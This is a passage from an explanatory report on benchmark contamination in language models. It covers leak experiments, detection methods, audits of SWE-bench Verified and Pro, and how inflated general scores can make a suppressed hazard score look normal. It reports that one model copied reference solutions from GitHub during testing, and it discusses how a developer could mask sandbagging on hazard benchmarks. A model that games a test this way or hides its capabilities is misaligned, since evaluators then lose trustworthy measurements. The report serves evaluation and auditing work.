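For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter learned the registry entries for half of the families, and the other learned the rest. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. So for every family, one adapter had seen the answer and the other hadn't, but both had received the same amount of training. The difference between their scores therefore can't come from the exposed tasks being easier.

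The experiment used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and produced 589,824 answers. Gains are in percentage points:

| Model and language | Unexposed score | Exposed score | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain with changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
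| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, so there is little doubt that exposure caused the gains. The size of the gains is harder to apply to other benchmarks, because the unexposed models could only guess, which left them 75 points of room to improve. Gemma's gain of 10.66 points means it memorized about 14% of the entries, despite seeing each one 64 times. If a model could already answer 75% of a benchmark's questions, memorizing the same share of items would add only about 3.6 points.

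The differences between the four gains are also difficult to interpret. Singh set the strength of the adapters separately for each model and language, at values between 0.28 and 0.44. The two strongest settings produced the two largest gains, so some of the variation may come from the settings. Each combination of model and language had only one pair of adapters, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Concentrated training of a small adapter is also very different from training a frontier model on trillions of words that include a few leaked pages.

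### How the dose changes the gain

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions instead of multiple-choice answers. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

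However, 100 copies of the test set take up a large share of the training data for models this small. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The copies therefore made up about a fifth of the training data for the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, and 2% for the largest, with 344 million. An accidental leak into a frontier model's training data would make up a far smaller share.

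The gain also depended on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the likeliest one. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies scored about 40 times lower than at zero, no better than the uncontaminated models. A model reciting a solution from memory has to get every token right, and one random slip can throw it off, so long solutions suffered more than short ones. Raising the temperature reduces inflation less on a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to recognise the right option. Two developers with equally contaminated models could report different inflation because they tested at different temperatures.

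Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted test items up to 256 times into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The same number of copies had less effect when there was more clean data, in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. In the smaller corpus, even a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Models trained on the items only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used 4 to 144 repetitions, also found that gains grew with repetition and could fade.

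A model may appear to have forgotten test items when it hasn't. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and MBPP (short Python exercises), near the start. By the end, these models had almost no advantage over copies that hadn't seen the test sets. The researchers then trained all the models on clean practice problems, and the advantage returned, at between 2 and 4 points in nearly every case. Gaps this small could partly be luck, because the error bars leave out variation between training runs. But developers put nearly every released model through post-training, so a measurement taken before it could miss inflation in the final product.

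### The same leak on different benchmarks

The best evidence on how benchmarks differ comes from a single model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, took the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens and simulated tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. They compared its scores with those of a twin that had never seen the items. The table gives the typical error in points when nobody corrects the score:

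| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |

These are root-mean-square errors, so the small errors for one copy are probably partly noise. With many copies, the errors are mostly inflation, which is five times as large on PopQA as on WinoGrande. This is probably because PopQA asks for little-known facts without offering options, so the model would have missed most of them without the leak. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing gets half the questions right.

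The error also depends on which items leak. The heavy dose produced an error of 0.5 points when the leaked items were the easiest MMLU questions and 29.2 points, out of a possible 30, when they were the hardest. The model and the number of leaked items were the same in both cases.

### Near-duplicates in an open training corpus

Those leaks were exact copies, which developers can filter out fairly easily. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* examines near-duplicates, which are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found near-duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. None of the standard filters they tried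 removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

In one experiment, researchers split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the seen and unseen halves, and near-duplicates raised it about as much as exact copies. On MBPP, a set of Python programming problems, exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half, while near-duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, near-duplicates barely raised accuracy, and one heavily altered kind lowered it by more than 8 points. This result is the least reliable because about half of the ZebraLogic test set was already in Olmo 3's training data.

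Deleting the leaked questions and rescoring the rest would have removed almost none of the inflation on MuSR, because scores also rose on unseen items. But in the *Hubble* experiments, exposure to some items rarely raised scores on others and sometimes lowered them, so a reviewer can't assume that a leak inflates scores on the rest of a benchmark.

The researchers also tested a more realistic level of exposure. They estimated from the MBPP matches that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were near-duplicates of any given test item. At that rate, including near-duplicates of half of MuSR in the fine-tuning data raised three models' scores on the other half by 9.9 to 11.4 points compared with clean fine-tuning.

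That dose may be higher than it sounds. The researchers duplicated 125 items at once, so near-duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the models went through that data ten times. Olmo 3's own data contained no near-duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap in the Olmo 3 run also arose because the clean model got worse during training. The result shows that near-duplicates can add about 10 points, but it's weak evidence that they typically do so in a frontier model.

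### Gains that survive rewording

Reviewers can look for inflation by rewording the test and checking whether the score drops. This would have missed nearly all the inflation in Singh's experiment, where rewording reduced the gain from exposure by at most 0.35 points because the leaked fact still answered the reworded question. For Gemma on SQL, a reviewer who treated the drop as the total inflation would have estimated about a third of a point instead of 10.66.

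By contrast, when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, their models' scores fell to almost zero, so a reworded test would have exposed all of the inflation. Those models were tiny and had memorised long solutions without being able to do the maths. Larger models seem better at using what they have seen in another form. For example, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points from training on reworded test questions. But size doesn't explain everything, since a Hubble model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions still couldn't answer the originals.

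Results also vary among models of the same size. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on known test items. The contaminated models scored 6 to 23 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded one, depending on the dose, after adjusting for the difference that rewording makes to a clean model. In the group with the largest average gap, the standard deviation between models was 16 points. When the reworded version had leaked instead, the gap was −9 points, so a reviewer relying on this comparison would have missed the contamination.

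The gap between the original and reworded scores therefore measures only the part of the gain that disappears when the questions are reworded. It's better to treat the gap as a minimum estimate of the gain, provided the new wording is no harder. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded HellaSwag, so a reviewer who didn't check the difficulty would wrongly conclude that they were heavily contaminated.

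### Gains that spread to related tasks

A model can use some of what it learns from leaked material on other benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that fine-tuning Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of MBPP raised its score on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Exact copies of MBPP produced no such improvement. After training on MuSR near-duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on a related set of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout, so they were a poor test of whether the skill transferred.

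The later stages of training can also affect how far a gain spreads. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, contaminated models that went through ordinary fine-tuning gained only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they also gained on related benchmarks that hadn't leaked, including GSMPlus and HumanEval. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so memory could explain some of the gain there, but it's a less likely explanation for the gain on HumanEval.

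Gains like these are only partly inflation, so a reviewer shouldn't subtract them in full. If Olmo 3 really became better at Python, it may also do better on a hazard benchmark that involves writing code to attack a network, and subtracting the whole gain could make a suppressed hazard score look normal. None of these experiments included a hazard benchmark, so we can only guess how much of a gain carries over to one.

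### From points to the predicted hazard score

Gains like these would raise the hazard score predicted for Model X, which has four general benchmarks and a slope of 0.9. In Singh's experiment, Gemma's SQL score rose from 25.01% to 35.67%, an increase of 0.508 on the logit scale (from −1.098 to −0.590). If one of Model X's four benchmarks were inflated by this much, the index would rise by 0.508 / 4 = 0.127 and the predicted logit by 0.9 × 0.127 = 0.114. The predicted hazard score would then rise from the correct 53.7% to 56.5%.

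In the MuSR experiment, Qwen3-8B at the estimated natural rate scored 68.9% on the unseen half, against 59.0% for its clean twin, a gain of 0.431 logits.

| Measured gain | Logits | Predicted hazard score, one benchmark inflated | Predicted hazard score, all four inflated | Fall in residual, one or all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 0.508 | 56.5% | 64.7% | 0.46 or 1.83 SD |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen MuSR | 0.431 | 56.1% | 63.1% | 0.39 or 1.55 SD |

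An honest model's chance of being falsely flagged rises from 2.3% to about 6% if one benchmark score rises by as much as Gemma's did, and to about 43% if all four do. The Qwen figures are the better guide because Gemma's score without exposure was no better than guessing. Correcting that score for guessing would bring it close to zero, which would make the gain in logits enormous.

### Why there is no standard deduction

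The experiments don't support subtracting a fixed number of points from every general score. Singh found an average gain of 6.33 points but says that the results don't amount to a "universal contamination correction". Wei and colleagues give a stronger reason to avoid a fixed number, since their error on MMLU ranged from 0.5 to 29.2 points depending only on which questions leaked.

The deduction lowers Model X's reported scores from 80%, 85%, 75% and 90% to 73.7%, 78.7%, 68.7% and 83.7%. The index falls from 1.604 to 1.188, below its genuine value of 1.275. The deduction takes points off the two benchmarks that never leaked and too few off the two that did. The residual shrinks from −2.26 to −0.76 standard deviations, and it would shrink by the same amount if no benchmark had leaked.

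Subtracting 6.33 points from the reference models' scores too would mostly cancel the correction. If the reviewer corrects only the model under review, every developer gets an allowance whether or not its model needs one. If a model had clean general scores like Model X's reported ones, its developer could lower an honest hazard score of 61% to 52% and the model would still fall exactly on the line.

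## Checking whether the general benchmarks leaked

Because no fixed deduction works, the reviewer has to find out which benchmarks leaked into which models. How much a reviewer can learn depends on access to the model and its training data. A developer can search its own training data. Researchers with an open model can examine the probability the model assigns to each token, or word fragment, in a text. An outsider testing a closed model often has only a chat window. All of these methods look for exposure, but they don't measure how many points it added.

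### Searching the training data

The usual search cuts each test item into short runs of text and looks for the same runs in the training data. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Someone then has to read the matches, since 13 matching words may be a famous quotation or a standard exam instruction. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treated every match as unconfirmed until a researcher had checked the original source.

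A confirmed match that includes the answer is the best evidence of exposure a reviewer can get. It also shows how many copies there are and at which stage the model trained on them, both of which affect how much the score rises.

The search misses anything with different wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, all the standard filters together removed only 10.9% of the confirmed near-duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Translations are even harder to find, because they share almost no strings with the original apart from names, numbers and code. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact matching can also miss solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data.

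Searches that allow inexact matches can find leaks that exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that matches similar words as well as identical ones, and lists 36 benchmark problems that only this kind of search flagged. The near-duplicate study found its candidates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. With a multilingual embedding model, the same method could catch some translations.

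Searching for near-duplicates with embeddings takes a lot of compute. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end GPUs, and that left out 99% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The result also depends heavily on how many matches are checked for each problem. Checking only the closest match would have found near-duplicates for 28% of CodeForces problems instead of 76%.

A reviewer can learn little from a developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its data without knowing which datasets the developer searched, what counted as a match and how far down the list of matches anyone looked. Olmo 3's developers ran a standard filter, but the leaked ZebraLogic questions remained word for word in their reinforcement learning data. They have since fixed the error.

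### Testing with token probabilities

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. A membership test uses this to judge whether a text was in the training data, but it is unreliable for a single item because many unseen sentences are also easy to predict.

A method called LLM Dataset Inference combines weak evidence from many items. The auditor calculates several measures of how predictable each item is to the model, both for the benchmark and for a comparison set that the model can't have seen. The auditor uses part of the data to learn how best to combine these measures, then runs a t-test on the rest to check whether the benchmark items are more predictable than the comparison items by more than chance would explain.

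A positive result indicates exposure only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran the test on OLMo 2, an open model with documented training data. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because those splits differ slightly from the test splits in difficulty or style.

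*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) makes a simple check for this problem a condition of a valid audit. The auditor trains a classifier to tell seen texts from unseen ones, using only the texts and not the model's output. If the classifier can do this, the two sets are too different to compare. When the researchers drew seen and unseen texts from different collections, the classifier ranked a random seen text above a random unseen one 95% of the time. A membership test on those texts could have come out positive for a model that had seen none of them.

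Zarzecki and colleagues also tested two methods that don't need unseen comparison items:

- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** trains a small model to write imitation items for comparison. With only 2,000 texts to learn from, the imitations were easy to tell from the real ones, and 12 of 32 results were correct. With nearly the full dataset to learn from, 23 were. Few benchmarks have that much text.
- **CoDeC** places another item from the same benchmark in front of the item under test. An example usually helps a model to predict unfamiliar material, but does little for material it has already learned. CoDeC's score is the share of items for which the example lowered the model's confidence, and a score above 80% counts as contamination. It gave nearly the same scores to data the model had trained on and held-out data from the same source. That is a serious weakness, since training on a benchmark's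 public training split is very different from training on its test questions.

Item-order tests, which Oren and colleagues introduced in 2024, check whether a model was exposed to the benchmark file as a whole. The auditor joins the items in their published order, calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, and repeats this with the items shuffled. For a model that has never seen the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other. Such a model would have a 1 in 200 chance of rating the published order as more likely than all of 199 random shuffles. A positive result is strong evidence of exposure, provided the published order is arbitrary and doesn't, for example, run from easy to hard. But the test will miss items that leaked one at a time or in a different order.

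How well a membership test detects a leak also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each leaked item and measured how far a simple membership score separated leaked items from held-out ones, compared with a clean copy of the model. The separation was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for items with scrambled words. It was about zero when only the answers and explanations leaked. A leaked answer key could therefore raise a score without this test detecting the leak.

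### How often these tests are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested the three methods they compared on 25 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and could check 335 results against known training data. Only 201 were correct, or 60%. Adding up their tables by method gives:

| Method | Correct results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
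| CoDeC (inconclusive results count as wrong) | 71 of 144 | 49% |

The errors were systematic. In one set of trials, CoDeC flagged every dataset, so it was right about the half that the models had trained on and wrong about the rest. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 right in those trials, where it had good comparison data. But for all seven medical models, it failed to detect training on one medical benchmark. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these figures.

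They conclude that the tests can't replace disclosure of the training data, but they see some value in running CoDeC on many models with the same dataset and looking for outliers. This suits residual review, where only differences in inflation matter. In their comparison of commercial model families, Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the others. A reviewer who found a gap like that between a model and its references would have a reason to investigate, but the gap wouldn't measure the difference in inflation.

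### Asking the model to recite

An auditor with only chat access can give the model an item's identifier or opening words and ask for the rest verbatim. The most useful details to check are ones nobody could work out, such as an odd variable name or the exact wording of a comment. A model that reproduces several of them has almost certainly seen the item or a close copy.

Matching the reference answer is much weaker evidence. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can often infer a similar bug fix from the description of the bug. A model that has memorised the fix may also write an equivalent one that looks different. Failure to recite is even weaker evidence that there was no leak, since the model may refuse the request or need a better prompt.

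The auditor therefore needs a comparison here too. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to edit in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench, the original version of SWE-bench Verified, and in up to 53% of cases on code from outside the benchmark. The second figure makes the first weaker evidence of memorisation.

*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving the model the same problem in separate sessions, because a memorised solution should stay the same while a reasoned one should vary. But a bug with one obvious fix will also produce the same answer each time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares successful solutions with the originals. On its test-writing tasks, the overlap was 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't rule out contamination.

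BenchChecker combines chat access to the model with public records. Bug-fixing benchmarks come from public code repositories, so the auditor first tests whether the model trained on the repository. Each prompt is a piece of code that recurs in the repository, with a continuation that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess. Suppose the model completes 10% of such prompts correctly for repositories it has never seen. If it had not trained on this repository either, the auditor would expect two correct completions out of 20, and would see six or more only about 1% of the time. The auditor then checks the repository's history to see whether the benchmark's fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

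When Wu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, only 174 of the 500 tasks counted as clean for the Claude 4 models and 149 for GPT-5. These counts are uncertain because the repository test's false positive rate on open models with known training data ranged from zero to 30%, depending on the model and benchmark. A flag also shows only that the model probably read the fixed code, which may help far less than reading the problem and its solution together.

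### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) is the most detailed public audit of a widely used benchmark. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The gold patch is the fix that the project's own programmers wrote.

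OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 could hardly have worked out the name from the task, but in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

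OpenAI then set up an automated search for memorised material. For every task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns, including writing the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared and how strong the evidence of contamination was. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. Staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

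All three models reproduced details they must have seen:

- **GPT-5.2** produced the gold patch from the task's identifier and part of a sentence in its description. The sentence said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess half of the fix from that, but the model also added the gold patch's check for a missing password.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and function that the fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
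- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier, and gave details of the task description along with the new text-matching rule and the exact line numbers of the change.

This is convincing evidence of exposure in every model tested. A reviewer can't tell from it what share of the tasks was exposed, because OpenAI published examples rather than rates. GPT-5 could also see the solutions, so the audit depends on the second judge to catch leading questions. Running the same procedure on new tasks that the three models couldn't have seen would have shown how often it gives a false alarm.

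The most important result for residual review is that models from three competing developers had all been exposed to some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the reference models are uncontaminated.

### Why faulty tests are a separate problem

The same audit found that many of the hidden tests were wrong. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

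The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not check the remaining 362 tasks.

Faulty tests lower a general benchmark score by rejecting correct solutions. The hazard score predicted from it is then too low, which can hide a real shortfall. A leak raises the general score and therefore the prediction, which can make an honest hazard score look too low. The remedies differ too, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. Repairing the tests doesn't help when a model has memorised the solutions, and a new task that replaces a leaked one can still have poor tests.

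However, the two faults can interact. If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, a clean model could score at most about 84%, while a model that had memorized the gold patches could score higher. A leak therefore raises scores most on the tasks with the worst tests. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, although the audit doesn't establish that it solved all of them from memory.

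Developers have responded differently, which makes their scores harder to compare. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened the benchmark for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline figures. A reviewer who puts a screened score on a line fitted to unscreened ones is comparing results on different sets of tasks.

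### What later audits found in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a recommendation that lasted about five months. OpenAI's search for memorised material had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

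The most thorough repair came in October, when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. By the paper's classification, 403 of these had the kinds of defect that lower scores by making correct solutions fail, and 56 had the kinds that make a task too easy. The rest had miscellaneous problems.

With internet access, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked access. The difference equals 16% of the benchmark. The model found these solutions during the test, so this is different from exposure in training, and membership tests and recitation prompts will not detect it. But it inflates the general score in the same way, so the reviewer should ask whether the model had internet access and check the records of what it did.

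The new version blocks such copying, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent memorisation, since the public fixes are older than the models they tested. The best system also solves 99.4% of the tasks, which leaves so little room for higher scores that the benchmark is a poor predictor for frontier models even if no model has memorised anything.

### What "no evidence of contamination" can mean

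An audit may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the audit was too weak. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the audit's power, the chance that it would find exposure of a given size if it were there.

Shihab and colleagues worked out that this power depends on the share of the benchmark the model has seen, the number of items, and how much the detector's scores differ between seen and unseen items. A detector gives every item a score, such as the probability the model assigns to its text. Let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If the model has seen a share α of the benchmark, the average detector score shifts by αe standard deviations. With *m* items, that average has a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is αe√m standard errors.

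A test with a 5% false positive rate needs a shift of 1.645 standard errors to give a positive result. To exceed that limit 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.841 larger. The total is 2.486, so the smallest share that the audit will usually find is

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

With e = 0.5 and 500 items, this is 2.486/(0.5 × 22.4), or 22%. Finding an exposed share of 10% with the same detector would take about 2,470 items, nearly five times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. The table gives the smallest detectable share for other cases:

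| Separation *e* | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

Small benchmarks are the hardest to audit. On a 30-question maths exam with e = 0.5, the audit would usually detect a leak only if the model had seen at least 91% of the questions.

The formula also assumes that the auditor already knows how the model scores on unseen items. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this from a limited number of clean comparison items, *n*, so *m* in the formula is replaced by 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 500 benchmark items and 250 comparison items, this value is only 167, and the smallest detectable share rises from 22% to 39%. Even a much longer benchmark couldn't bring that share below 31% with only 250 comparison items.

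Perfect recall of 22% of a benchmark's items raises the logit of the benchmark score by at least 0.25. If all four of Model X's general benchmarks had leaked to that extent, its residual would fall by at least 0.9 standard deviations. Even under ideal conditions, the audit would miss the leak in any given benchmark about a fifth of the time.

Shihab and colleagues warn that when their formula gives a small number of items, that number is too low. They tested the formula on nine combinations of model and text that had passed their validity checks, with much stronger detectors than the one in the example. It gave between 14 and 72 items, which should have provided 80% power. The actual power was between 1% and 74%, and the number of items was typically only about 60% of what the audit needed. They recommend simulating the planned test on items known to be seen or unseen. In eight of the nine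 cases, this produced a plan with 79% to 92% power, and in the other it correctly gave no number.

An outsider usually can't run that simulation, or even measure *e*, because both require items known to be in the closed model's training data and similar items that aren't. The developer may have both sets. Without its help, an outsider can at best calculate the smallest detectable share for several plausible values of *e* and report the range.

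### What to record

For each benchmark and each model, the audit should hand on the method, the access the auditor had, the power and the finding. This applies to the reference models as well as the model under review. An invented record for the second of Model X's general benchmarks, with 500 items and 20 reference models, might look like this:

| Model | Access and method | Power | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
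| Model X | Training data; string and embedding search | Found 85% of planted paraphrases | Exposed: 40% of items, with answers |
| 5 reference models | Token probabilities; membership test with 250 comparison items | Usually finds a share of 39% or more, if e = 0.5 | No exposure found |
| 3 reference models | Chat only; recitation prompts | Not measured | One item recited; share unknown |
| 12 reference models | None | None | Unknown |

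The power formula doesn't apply to a search of the training data, but the developer can check the search by planting paraphrases and translations of test items in a copy of the data and counting how many it finds. The auditor can check the recitation prompts by trying them on material the model is known to have read.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* records missing evidence as "unknown", which is a useful rule here. Nobody found a leak in 17 of the 20 reference models, but 12 of those were never tested, and the test on the other five could easily have missed a leak of 30%. Marking all 17 "clean" would make Model X look like the only seriously contaminated model, and its low residual would seem to have an innocent explanation.

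## Estimating the inflation in a particular model

An audit can confirm that 40% of a benchmark's items were in Model X's training data, answers included, without measuring how many points this added to the model's score. The predicted hazard score depends on that gain, so the reviewer has to estimate it by comparing scores.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

The most direct comparison is with a fresh counterpart, a new set of items that the model can't have seen, matched to the benchmark in content and difficulty. If the two sets are equally hard, any drop in the model's score from the old items to the new ones is inflation. They rarely are, because new questions tend to be slightly harder or easier than the originals. The reference models can be used to check for a difference in difficulty.

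The reviewer runs the reviewed model and the reference models on both sets, with the same prompts, tools and thinking effort, and then fits a line through the reference models' scores:

$$\text{logit}(\text{old}) = c + k\,\text{logit}(\text{fresh})$$

The constants *c* and *k* describe how much harder or easier the fresh set is than the old one. The line predicts an old-set score from Model X's fresh-set score, and the estimated inflation is Model X's actual old-set score minus that prediction.

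Model X's developer reports a score of 85% on the second of its general benchmarks. Suppose the model scores 70% on a fresh counterpart, a raw drop of 15 points. Reference models that score 70% on the fresh set score 75% on the old one, so the fresh set is harder. With k = 1, c is 1.099 − 0.847 = 0.251. The expected logit for Model X is 0.847 + 0.251 = 1.099 and its actual logit is 1.735, so the inflation is 0.636 logits, or 10 points, rather than the 15 points a reviewer would have estimated without the reference models.

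With 500 old items and 200 fresh ones, the inflation estimate has a standard error of 0.20 logits from chance alone. Its 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 1.03 logits, or 3 to 18 points. Uncertainty in *c* and *k* widens the interval further.

The reference models may have been trained on the old items too. If so, *c* includes their average inflation, and the method estimates only how much more Model X's score is inflated than theirs. That is the right quantity for residual review, as long as the reviewer uses the same reference models for the hazard line.

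The best-known early example is GSM1k (2024), for which researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match GSM8K. Some families of open models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time barely dropped. *ConStat* (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It defines contamination by performance, as a score that doesn't carry over to suitable reference benchmarks, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which items are clean. Depending on the reference benchmark, the test separates three kinds of contamination:

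- **Syntax-specific:** the advantage disappears when someone rewords the items.
- **Sample-specific:** the advantage survives rewording but not new items of the same kind.
- **Benchmark-specific:** the advantage extends to new items of the same kind but not to other benchmarks of the same skill.

Test-task training mostly produces benchmark-specific inflation, which a fresh counterpart alone won't reveal because practice raises the old and fresh scores together. In the near-duplicate experiment on MuSR, accuracy rose about as much on the unseen half of the benchmark as on the seen half. A fresh set written to the same template would have shown almost no inflation. A reviewer who suspects practice therefore needs a second comparison with a benchmark that tests the same skill in another format.

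*ConStat* reports very high contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi 34B and high contamination in Llama 3 70B. These models are far too old to represent current ones, but some were among the most popular open models of their day. A line fitted to reference models of that generation would probably have reflected a good deal of inflation.

### The CharXiv remix

A more recent comparison of frontier models is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. One of the benchmarks in the card's contamination section is CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers.

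Anthropic staff first looked for exposure by picking items with distinctive answers and searching the whole pretraining corpus for exact matches. The filters against test images had worked well, but most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the corpus as text. Staff then rewrote 100 items by hand, changing the right answer but keeping the difficulty about the same. For example, they might ask for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest.

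Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to contribute much to its model's score.

All three models did better on the remix, which is decent evidence against large inflation, since a model reciting memorised answers would have got the rewritten questions wrong. It would have lost more points than memorisation had added, because it would also have missed questions it could have worked out. But the result doesn't exclude a gain of a few points, because the new items may have been easier. If a clean model would score 6 points higher on the remix than on the original, and memorised answers add 4 points to the original score, a contaminated model would still score 2 points higher on the remix, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the leak.

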